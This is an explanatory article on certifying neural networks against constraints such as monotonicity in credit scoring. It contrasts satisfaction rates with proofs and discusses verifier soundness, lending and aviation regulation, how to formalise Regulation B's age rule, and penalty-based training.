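# Certifying that a trained model satisfies a constraint: guarantees versus improved satisfaction

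## What it means for a trained model to satisfy a constraint

Certifying a trained model means producing evidence, which someone other than its developer can check, that the model obeys a stated rule on every input in a stated range. For example, an aircraft's collision-avoidance network must never give certain unsafe advice, and a credit score should not fall because the applicant earns more. Researchers have devised many ways to get models to obey such rules, but Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) observe in *SMiLE* that most of them raise the degree of satisfaction without certifying that the rule holds. The difference is easy to overlook because a model that nearly always obeys a rule can pass every test that anyone has run, just as a model that always obeys it would.

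### A small network with a small flaw

A neural network is a function built from many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Because a ReLU is linear on either side of zero, a network of ReLUs is made up of linear pieces. Within each piece, the output changes at a constant rate as an input changes, and that rate can change abruptly at the boundaries between pieces.

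Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over a set of examples. Inputs outside that set do not affect the loss. A constraint does not affect it either unless the developer adds a penalty, a term that grows with the violations, and this penalty usually covers only sampled inputs too.

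The rule in the credit example is monotonicity: the output never falls when a chosen input rises and all other inputs stay the same. Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes an applicant's income x1 and a second attribute x2, say the length of the credit history, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes the score

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) − 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.98).

The lender wants f never to fall as income x1 rises. Over almost the whole square of possible applicants, the second ReLU outputs zero and the score equals the income. Once x1 + x2 passes 1.98, the second ReLU subtracts three times the excess, so the slope in x1 drops from 1 to 1 − 3 = −2. An applicant with x2 = 1 and an income of 0.98 scores 0.98. Raising the income to 1 lowers the score to 1 − 3·0.02 = 0.94.

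The slope is negative only in the triangle with corners (0.98, 1), (1, 0.98) and (1, 1), which covers one five-thousandth of the square. The weights in this example are invented to keep the flaw small. Networks trained on real data can do far worse. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) fitted ordinary ReLU networks to four public datasets and kept the best ones found by grid search. In the worst case, 98 percent of the data points could each be paired with another point so that the pair violated monotonicity.

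### A claim about every input, and an average

A learned constraint is a property that a trained model f is supposed to have, through its training or its design. It is a universal statement that P(x, f(x)) holds for all x in X, where X is the set of inputs under consideration (the domain) and P(x, f(x)) is a property of an input and the model's output on it. A counterexample is an input, or a pair of inputs, on which the model breaks the constraint. The statement is true exactly when no counterexample exists. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, this is why programs that try to prove such a property in practice search for an input that violates it.

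A satisfaction rate, by contrast, is the share of tested inputs on which the constraint holds. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) defines two such rates, one over random samples and one over adversarial samples, which are inputs that a search has selected as likely to violate the constraint. If a model passes 10,000 tests and fails the next, its rate drops only from 100 percent to about 99.99 percent, but that one failure disproves the universal statement that the constraint holds on every input, however many later tests succeed.

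The rate also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. If the tester checks the sign of the slope at random points in the square, the credit network passes at 99.98 percent of them. If the tester compares random pairs of applicants who differ only in income, the richer applicant scores lower in about eight pairs in a million, so the network passes on 99.9992 percent. The rate among the lender's actual customers could be very poor if they are concentrated in the top corner. Whether the constraint holds for every input doesn't depend on the sampling, but it does depend on the domain. If both inputs are capped at 0.99, x1 + x2 can never exceed 1.98, so the second unit never switches on and the constraint holds.

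A refutation of such a statement is easier to check than a proof, because you only have to run the network on the two inputs and compare the outputs. The annual competition for verifiers, programs that try to prove a property of a trained network or find a counterexample, relies on this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation and run its counterexample through the network themselves. Tools gain 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

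A model that satisfies a constraint on a million tested inputs may still violate it on an untested one. Showing that no counterexample exists in a stated set of inputs requires a certificate, which is evidence that someone else can check.

### Properties that compare two outputs

A relational property, such as monotonicity, compares the model's outputs on two or more inputs, whereas "the score is never negative" can be checked on one input and its output. For example, one applicant's score of 0.94 doesn't show a violation of monotonicity until it is compared with the 0.98 of another applicant who has a lower income and the same credit history. Francobaldi and colleagues' general form covers both kinds of property: for all inputs in the domain, if a condition Q holds among the inputs, then a condition R holds among the outputs. For monotonicity of the credit score, Q requires that applicants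 a and b agree in x2 and that a's income is no higher than b's, and R requires that f(a) is no higher than f(b).

A verifier therefore has to analyze two runs of the same network at once. The standard language for verification queries used to allow only one network with one input, so users merged two copies of the network into a single file and verified that instead of the deployed file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version in which the user declares the network twice and marks the second declaration as equal to the first. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that, despite the second run, checking monotonicity for ReLU networks is in the same complexity class as checking that a single output stays within an interval. In practice, Francobaldi and colleagues still find properties of this kind harder to handle when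 they cover the whole domain, because the search runs over every pair of inputs.

Monotonicity can be checked one point at a time, without comparing pairs of inputs, because a smooth function is monotonic in an input exactly when its slope in that input is nowhere negative. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses this condition. For the credit network, it is enough to check the slope on each flat piece, which reveals the triangle where the slope is negative. Applicants outside the triangle can also be part of a violation. An applicant at (0.95, 1), where the slope is positive, scores 0.95, while the applicant at (1, 1) scores only 0.94.

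A property also has a scope, either local (it must hold only near given inputs) or global (it must hold over the whole domain). The most studied local property is robustness. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier as robust if every input within a distance ε of a fixed reference input gets the same label as the reference. The paper's global version lets both inputs vary and requires any two inputs in the domain that lie within ε of each other to have outputs within δ of each other.

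The lender's rule is global because it applies to every possible applicant. Plotting the score against one feature at a time cannot show that the rule holds, even for a single applicant. Liu and colleagues trained a small network with a monotonicity penalty on COMPAS, a dataset of scores for the risk of reoffending, in which the score should be monotonic in 4 of the 13 features. For one individual, they plotted the score against each of the four features in turn, and every curve was monotonic. Yet they found another input that scored higher than this individual, although none of its four monotonic features was higher and the other nine were identical. The plots had covered only four lines through a single point, and the violation appeared when several features changed together.

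### Sound and complete

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard tests of a verifier's quality, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it fails, and complete if it proves every property that holds.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues give a less trivial example, a program that searches for a counterexample and returns "true" if it finds none. This program is complete, because there is no counterexample to find when the constraint holds, but it is unsound, because it can miss one that exists. On the credit network, a modest random search would usually miss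 the triangle and wrongly return "true".

Bounds that are correct but loose cause the opposite failure. For example, the credit score is never negative, but a verifier may be unable to prove it. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.02. A verifier that combines these ranges without checking whether their extremes can occur together gets a lowest possible score of 0 − 3·0.02 = −0.06. The actual score never goes that low because the second ReLU switches on only for incomes above 0.98. Fukuda and colleagues call the resulting report of a violation a false alarm. Running the network on the alleged counterexample shows whether it violates the property.

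For someone who needs a certificate, unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness because it means the certificate may be false. With an incomplete method, a model that satisfies the constraint may go without a certificate, or its developer may need more computing time to get one.

Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), a sound verifier must also produce only genuine counterexamples, and a complete one must reach a proof or a counterexample in finite time. A tool that reports false alarms as violations is therefore unsound under this definition, though it may be sound under that of Szász and colleagues. A more serious problem is that the f in a proof is normally the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds its numbers. Szász and colleagues prove that soundness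 for the exact network does not imply soundness for the deployed program.

### The kinds of claim, in order

Developers who report that a model "satisfies" a constraint may be making any of five claims. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest and applies each to the credit network.

| Claim | What it covers | What it assumes | On the credit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | The inputs in the test | An accurate record of the test | About 99.98 percent of random points pass |
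| Statistical certificate | A new input from a stated distribution, with a small permitted chance of violation | Samples that really come from that distribution; a stated confidence | "At most 0.1 percent of random points fail" is true |
| Check of one output | The input at hand and, for a relational property, everything to compare it with | A correct check, run every time | Fails at (1, 1), where an income of 0.98 scores more |
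| Local certificate | Every input near a given one | A sound proof; a sensible choice of "near" | Available within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5) |
| Global certificate | Every input in the domain | A sound proof; a domain that matches actual use | Impossible on the full square; available with inputs capped at 0.99 |

A statistical certificate uses the violation rate observed in a sample to bound how often violations will occur on new inputs. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) gives the usual form of the guarantee, which is that, with a chosen confidence, the probability that a new sample fails is at most ε. Both the confidence and the bound depend on the distribution the samples came from. Some methods assume more. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a method for regulators that requires certain of the model's confidence scores to follow a normal distribution, if necessary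 after a transformation. They acknowledge that this does not hold everywhere, and they exclude deliberate attacks. That exclusion matters for credit scoring, because an applicant who discovers that declaring less income raises the score can choose what to declare, and the resulting input is not a random sample.

It is debatable whether a check of one output ranks above a statistical certificate, which covers the whole population but allows exceptions. The check allows no exceptions in the one case it covers, so running it on every output before release, with a safe fallback for failures, protects each person the model scores. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes such a check, which certifies that no small change to the input could have altered the classification.

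A local certificate proves that a constraint holds for every input in a neighbourhood. In the example from *FAME* (2026), every slightly altered version of a picture of a handwritten 7 must still score highest as a 7. Papers often report the share of test inputs for which such a proof succeeded. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) verified an average of 97.4 percent of test images against a rule about confusing clothing with footwear. This is a strong result, but it is still a satisfaction rate, based on proofs instead of tests. The proofs do not cover the inputs between the neighbourhoods, so the figure does not mean that 97.4 percent of a global proof is complete.

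*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, draws the lines differently. It grades verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof counts as the case where the bound is zero. Grouping the two makes sense for overall risk, where one chance in a billion may be as good as none, but it blurs the difference between rare violations and none, which determines whether a model satisfies a constraint. For uniformly random applicants, 0.0002 is a sound upper bound on the chance of landing where the credit network's slope is negative, but the network still violates the constraint.

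A global certificate is the only one of the five that rules out every counterexample in the domain, and its value depends on the choice of domain. The proof for inputs capped at 0.99 is valid, but it does not cover the applicant at (1, 1).

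## What laws and regulators require, and how to write it as a property

Lending and aviation are the usual examples of fields where a model must obey rules. As of late 2026, the main US and European texts in these fields don't require proof that it does, although regulators are often said to demand it. Most require testing and evidence in proportion to the risk. Where they mention formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system, they mostly treat them as one option among several. A rule can still be a universal statement, meaning that it must hold in every case it covers, and a developer who wants to be certain of meeting it must first turn the legal wording into a formula.

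### Reasons to want a proof

Laws against discrimination protect individual people, so a good average is no defence. Under *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a US fair-lending rule written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender discriminates against an applicant by treating them less favourably than others, and a single case is enough. This gives lenders some reason to prove that a model treats every possible applicant fairly, but such a proof also covers people who will never apply, and the law protects those who do. For them, a reliable check of each score would be enough.

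Rare errors can also affect many people. If 10 million applicants were spread evenly over the square in the credit example, about 2,000 would fall in the triangle where a higher income lowers the score. Yet a lender who tested the model on 1,000 random applicants before launch would have an 82 percent chance of drawing none from the triangle.

Some people will look for such flaws on purpose. For example, a broker might submit many applications, varying the declared income until the score goes up. This matters less for features that applicants can't easily misstate, such as age, which a lender can check against a document.

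An auditor who relies on a developer's test report has to trust the developer to choose suitable test inputs and report failures honestly. A certificate removes much of the need for that trust if the auditor can check it independently, which usually requires access to the model's weights.

### Lending: an exact rule and statistical evidence

In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is the new text and describes several kinds of evidence. Developers test a model on data kept out of training and on data from other periods. In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened later, for example whether borrowers with a given score repaid. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which independent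 experts criticise the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

These methods are good at finding a model that predicts badly, but they can easily miss a broken constraint. In the credit example, the scores of 0.94 and 0.98 may both agree with observed repayment as closely as anyone can measure, and one of the two applicants may not exist. Outcomes analysis won't reveal the violation unless somebody first thinks to compare the pair.

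The Federal Reserve also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so an ordinary neural network for credit scoring is in scope. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The bulletin announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, so more specific expectations may follow.

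A bank could still use a proof, such as a certificate of monotonicity, when it validates a model. Validation includes assessing whether the model's design is sound, and the guidance leaves the method open. Where theoretical analysis is impractical, it suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models. A certificate would be most useful for models that a bank buys, because the Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold the code, data or methodology. However, the certificate would be hard to check if the vendor also withheld the weights.

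Regulation B, unlike the guidance, is binding law, and its text changed in 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB published the final rule on 22 April and it took effect on 21 July. The rule ends the use of the "effects test", under which a practice that looks neutral could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use statistical analyses of this kind under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* now states that the Act does not provide for the test.

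The change affects what kind of property a lender has to check. An effects test compares rates between groups, such as the approval rates of older and younger applicants, so its result depends on who applies. The remaining rules cover how a lender treats applicants, and some of them can be written as statements about every possible pair of applicants.

The age rule is one of these. A lender may use age as a predictive variable in a credit scoring system as long as it does not give an elderly applicant's age a negative value. This condition is exact, but the evidence that Regulation B specifies is statistical and concerns the soundness of the system rather than its treatment of age. To use age at all, the lender needs a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The lender must build the system on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, validate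 it by accepted statistical principles, and revalidate it periodically. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official interpretation, gives the example of calculating the delinquency rate for each range of scores.

A system that fails these conditions becomes a "judgmental" system, in which the lender may consider age only to assess some other relevant element, such as how long an applicant's employment income will last. A lender could therefore prove that its model satisfies the age rule and still lose the right to score age because the model no longer predicts defaults.

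Regulation B does not contain the rule from the credit example, that a score may never fall when income rises. The CFPB notes that a lender need not consider income at all. A lender may still have good reasons to adopt the rule, such as being able to explain a refusal sensibly, but it should not present the rule as a requirement of Regulation B.

### Aviation: proof as one means of compliance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to asking for proof. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, sets objectives for machine learning in aviation and pairs many of them with an "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence EASA expects to accept. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive guidance.

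Formal methods come up mainly under two objectives. Under the first, LM-13, EASA asks applicants to verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. It wants test cases for this, including adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the intended conditions. It calls formal methods promising for this verification, but writes that in the current state of research they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It suggests using an optimisation solver to find inputs that the model gets wrong and then retraining on them. This may well make the model more robust, but it does not prove that the retrained model satisfies any property.

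The wording is stronger for objective IMP-06. After training, engineers convert a model to run on the target hardware, for instance by changing the number format. They must then verify that the conversion has not damaged the model's properties, and EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary. These methods would show that the deployed model keeps the trained model's properties within stated tolerances, but if the trained model breaks a rule, a faithful copy breaks it too. The objective still fills a gap, because soundness for the exact network does not carry over to the deployed program, as Szász and colleagues proved.

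For most other objectives, EASA relies on tests and statistics. The applicant defines an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the model is meant to work, and shows that the tests cover it. In a closing check, LM-16, the applicant evaluates performance across all pairs of the domain's parameters. If there are ten parameters, such as altitude and visibility, each divided into five ranges, there are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations to cover. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would mean covering 5^10, or almost 9.8 million. Testing pairs is a sensible approach, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three parameters take particular values.

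EASA also asks for generalisation bounds. These limit the gap G between a model's error in development and its error in operation, in the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap allowed and δ is the chance that the bound fails. One classical bound that EASA quotes is

G < √[(d·log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. With d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 0.001, the bound comes to about 0.55. A model that made no errors in training could then be wrong more than half the time in operation. To bring the bound down to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples.

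EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonably large amount of data, and it suggests bounds from a large separate test set as an alternative. Even a tight bound limits only an average error, so it provides only a statistical certificate.

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have also tried formal methods on an industrial model. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the results, which the partners reported in April 2023. The model was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. The partners combined formal methods with statistical techniques to assess the quality of the data, the stability and robustness of the model, and whether it behaved as intended. They concluded that formal methods can supply evidence for key certification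 objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models with many inputs. The project is good evidence that proof has a place in aviation, but weaker evidence that proof is practical for the most critical functions, because maintenance staff have much more time to question an estimate than a crew has to question a system that is steering the aircraft.

EASA is now turning its concepts into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent publications,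 which included a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper but not the second notice. Issue 3, which EASA (2026) had opened for comments until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

The general standard in the conference paper is evidence proportionate to a system's impact on safety and operations. EASA adds that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, the process of showing that users can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. EASA is therefore prepared to accept checks on outputs in place of evidence about the tool.

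Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, in a joint working group of the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE. In June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the planned publication date as the end of 2026. Aircraft makers also have to deal with more than one regulator. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, describe US and EU regulators' policies and verification methods as complementary but, for now, different.

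### The EU AI Act and the standard on formal methods

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, whose first step is to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights (quoted in Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). The article also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. A probabilistic threshold allows some rate of failure, so a statistical certificate suits it better than a claim that no counterexample exists. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider could offer a proof as part of the evidence under either article, but neither requires one.

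The original Act applied these requirements to credit scoring from 2 August 2026 and to AI in many regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU institutions then began negotiating a delay. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission wanted the start to depend on a decision that standards and other compliance aids were available, while the Parliament preferred fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. The latest amended version is therefore a better guide for planning than the 2024 text. The requirements reach aircraft separately through EASA's rules, under Article 108 of the Act, which amends the basic EU regulation on aviation safety.

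ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is the only one of these documents that is wholly about proof. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract makes it binding, so it helps developers who have already decided to produce a proof. Robustness is only one kind of constraint. The credit network's score never changes by more than twice the change in income, which is a robustness property, but the network still violates monotonicity.

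None of these regimes makes a proof over the whole input domain a general condition for using a model.

| Text | Legal force | Evidence it asks for | Place of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Guidance without enforceable standards | Testing, outcomes analysis and independent challenge, in proportion to risk | Optional |
| Regulation B, age rule | Binding | Statistical validation of the scoring system | Optional, though it can support compliance with the rule |
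| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Preliminary guidance | Tests, statistics and analysis | One means of showing robustness; EASA expects formal or similar methods for checking a converted model |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding from their date of application | Risk management, tests against set thresholds, appropriate robustness | Optional |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | Formal analysis of robustness | The subject of the standard |

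### Writing the age rule as a formula

A lender may still want to prove that its model obeys a rule, and Regulation B's age rule is a good one to try because its wording is precise. The CFPB counts applicants aged 62 or older as elderly. It defines a factor as negative if it is less favourable to elderly applicants than the lender's experience warrants, or less favourable than the factor for the younger age class that the lender favours most. In its official comments, the CFPB explains that for systems that award points by age, the second condition means elderly applicants must get at least as many points as the most favoured younger class.

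Write f(a, z) for the score of an applicant of age a whose application is otherwise z, where a higher score is better. Let Z be the set of possible values of z. The second part of the definition then becomes:

for all z in Z, all y from 18 to 61 and all e from 62 to 100, f(e, z) ≥ f(y, z).

In the terms of the previous section, this is a global relational property. It is weaker than monotonicity in age. Suppose a lender awards 10 points to applicants under 30, 25 points from 30 to 44, 20 points from 45 to 61, 22 points from 62 to 74, and 15 points from 75. Both elderly bands break the rule because they get fewer than the 25 points given to the most favoured younger class, even though the score rises at 62. If the lender raises both bands to 25, the formula holds, although applicants still lose five points when they turn 45. Requiring a score that never falls with age would also satisfy the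 formula, but it would rule out many lawful scorecards and might reduce accuracy.

On a scorecard, age adds the same number of points whatever else is in the application, so it is clear what the factor for age is. In a neural network the effect of age can vary with every other input, and the legal wording doesn't settle which comparison counts. Take a model that gives these scores to applicants who differ only in age and in whether they own a home:

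| Age | Renter | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 620 | 640 |
| 50 | 610 | 670 |
| 65 | 615 | 675 |

If half of the applicants rent, the most favoured younger age is 50, with an average score of 640. The 65-year-olds score higher than the 50-year-olds in both columns, so the model complies on one reading. But a renter scores 620 at age 30 and only 615 at age 65, which violates the formula. The formula expresses the stricter reading, so a lender that proves its model satisfies the formula complies on either reading.

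### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits the first part of the definition, which would need a second inequality, f(e, z) ≥ w(e, z), where w is the score that the lender's experience warrants. Suppose that, in the lender's data, applicants over 75 repay more reliably than anyone else. Giving them the same 25 points as the most favoured younger class satisfies the formula, but their record may warrant more. The lender has to estimate w from past loans, so w has a margin of error and changes as new loans mature. A verifier can prove that f never falls below a given w, but checking w itself requires loan data.

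The formula also covers only the score, while the general rule in Regulation B prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction. The CFPB warns that discrimination could arise where staff use discretion alongside a scoring system. If a loan officer can override the score, or a separate program sets the interest rate, a proof about f does not cover those steps.

A model without an age input satisfies the formula automatically, because its score cannot change when only age does. It might still lower applicants' scores for a proxy, a feature that stands in for age because mostly older people have it. Under the current text, the CFPB treats a neutral criterion as unlawful only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. Analyzing the network cannot establish what the lender intended.

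Another rule in the same part of the regulation is hard to formalise. A lender may not discount income because it comes from a pension or a part-time job, but it may discount income that is unreliable in the applicant's actual circumstances. A verifier could show that the type of income does not affect the score when everything else is equal, but whether the lender has judged the applicant's circumstances fairly depends on evidence outside the model.

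The formula is stricter than the law in one respect. Some lenders use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The CFPB does not treat this system as scoring age, because the second card covers a wide age range that includes the elderly, so the rule on negative values does not apply. But the formula fails if any application would earn more on the card for the young. A verifier would then report a counterexample that does not violate Regulation B. If a lender put elderly applicants on a card with a narrower age range, the system would score age, and the lender would have to ensure that the system did not disadvantage them.

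### Choosing the domain, the protected feature and the tolerance

A verifier needs exact values for things that a regulation leaves to common sense, starting with the domain. Regulation B counts age in completed years, so only whole numbers matter, and a verifier that treats age as continuous may report a violation at 61.5 that no applicant can cause. The formula covers 1,716 pairs of ages, from 44 younger ages and 39 older ones, and for each pair it applies to every z in Z.

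It is harder to decide which values of z to include. An applicant under 62 who first borrowed at 18 has less than 44 years of credit history, so a 75-year-old with 50 years has no real counterpart among younger applicants. If Z allows a 30-year-old to have 50 years of history, the proof may fail because of people who cannot exist. If the lender excludes impossible combinations, the formula doesn't limit how the model scores the 75-year-old. The lender could add a condition for such cases, such as requiring that the score not fall as history grows beyond 44 years, but the regulation doesn't supply one.

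The domain also has to match the inputs the model scores in use. If the proof covers incomes up to $500,000, the lender must handle applicants with higher incomes another way. It could send them to a loan officer, so that the model scores only incomes the proof covers, but the officer would have to follow the stricter rule on age for judgmental systems.

The formula depends on the protected feature. For age, Regulation B allows a difference in one direction, so the formula is an inequality. The CFPB does not allow any other protected characteristic as a variable in a scoring system. For race, the matching formula would be f(r, z) = f(r′, z) for any two values r and r′, and the simplest way to satisfy it is to leave race out of the inputs. The proof is then trivial, but it does not rule out that another input acts as a proxy for race.

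The remaining choice is whether to allow a tolerance. Computers round their numbers, so an engineer may prefer to prove f(e, z) ≥ f(y, z) − τ for some small τ. The CFPB's comment on points doesn't allow this, because elderly applicants must get the same number or more. Even a small τ can also change a decision at a threshold. Suppose the lender rounds scores to whole points and approves applicants at 650. A younger applicant with a raw score of 649.6 gets 650 and the loan, while an older one with 649.3 gets 649 and a refusal, although their raw scores differ by only 0.3. Setting τ = 0 prevents this, because rounding never reverses the order of two scores. In aviation, by contrast, EASA expects applicants to state how far the outputs of the converted model may differ from the original's. The tolerance is then part of the requirement, and engineers can justify it from what the aircraft needs.

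### A valid proof of the wrong formula

A proof can be free of errors and still mislead, if the formula does not match the rule. Lenders often compute new features from the raw application before they pass it to the model. Suppose one of these is r, the applicant's years of credit history h divided by the years of adult life so far, counting the current one:

r = h / (a − 17).

And suppose that the model turns out to compute the score

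m(a, r) = 500 + a + 100r.

The lender uses a verifier to check whether the score can ever fall when age rises and the other input, r, stays the same. Each extra year adds one point, so the verifier proves that the score cannot fall for any value of r. The lender files the certificate as evidence that the model never lowers anyone's score because of age.

Suppose two applicants each have ten years of credit history. At age 30, r is 10/13, or about 0.77, and the score is about 607. At 70, r is 10/53, or about 0.19, and the score is about 589. The older applicant scores 18 points lower, although the two application forms differ only in age. The verifier made no mistake, but the lender held r fixed, and r has to change when age changes and the credit history does not.

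The correct property is about f(a, h) = m(a, h/(a − 17)), which takes the fields of the application form as inputs and computes r from them. This is harder to verify, because dividing by a − 17 means the function is no longer piecewise linear. But ages are whole numbers, so the lender can check the 1,716 pairs of ages one at a time. Once both ages are fixed, r is h times a constant, so a verifier for ReLU networks can handle each pair. On this model the check would fail at the pair (30, 70) with h = 10, and the lender would learn that the rule it had certified was not the one in the regulation.

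## Training a model to respect the constraint, and what that leaves unproved

Once a lender has written its rule as a formula, it can train the model to obey the rule. Training lowers a loss, so the developer needs a number that is zero when the model obeys the rule and grows as the model breaks it. The main methods differ in how they compute this number and how much weight they give it. Any of them can make violations much rarer, and some of the resulting models have none, but the training run does not show which models these are.

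### A penalty on violations

The simplest method adds a penalty to the loss. If the score's slope in income must never be negative, the loss becomes

L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ρ · (1/M) Σ max(0, −s(uⱼ))².

The first average runs over N training examples xᵢ with known answers yᵢ. The second runs over M points uⱼ where the developer checks the rule, and s(u) is the slope in income at u. The weight ρ sets how much violations count relative to prediction errors. The points uⱼ need no known answers, so the developer can draw them from anywhere in the domain.

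In the credit network, the slope is −2 in the small triangle and 1 everywhere else, so the mean squared penalty over the whole square is 4 × 0.0002 = 0.0008. A training step normally uses a small batch of points, and a batch of 256 random points misses the triangle about 95 percent of the time. The penalty and its gradient are then exactly zero, so that batch's penalty has no effect on the weights. In most of the remaining batches, one point lands in the triangle, the penalty is 4/256, or about 0.016, and the step slightly lowers the coefficient of 3 on the second ReLU.

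How far the coefficient falls depends on the data and on the form of the penalty. Suppose that applicants are spread evenly over the square and that their true scores dip in the triangle, so that the coefficient that best fits the data is 3, while the rule allows at most 1. If training can change only this coefficient, the minimum of the loss can be worked out by hand. With ρ = 1, it lies at about 1.00013, so the slope in the triangle is −0.00013, which still slightly violates the rule. A larger ρ shrinks the violation but never removes it, because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero. A penalty proportional to the violation, max(0, −s), has the same gradient for small violations as for large ones, and any ρ above 0.0003 brings the coefficient to exactly 1.

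Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) explain in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* that, more generally, a linear penalty can give the exact constrained solution at a large enough finite weight, while a squared one typically does so only as the weight goes to infinity. They also point out that once the rule holds at every sampled point, either penalty has no gradient, so only the data loss still moves the network, and it may move it back into violation. The penalty corrects this only after it has happened. When they trained a network on a different task with no data loss, the penalty removed the measured violations within about 2,000 steps and the weights then stopped changing.

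### Lagrangian methods

Choosing the penalty weight ρ can take many training runs. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) describe a network required to have at least half of its weights set to zero, for which a systematic search for a suitable ρ took seven full runs. They also object that a fixed ρ hides how strict the requirement is. A developer who lowers ρ has relaxed the rule, but the change looks like routine tuning. An auditor therefore can't tell from the statement "we trained with a monotonicity penalty" how well the model complies.

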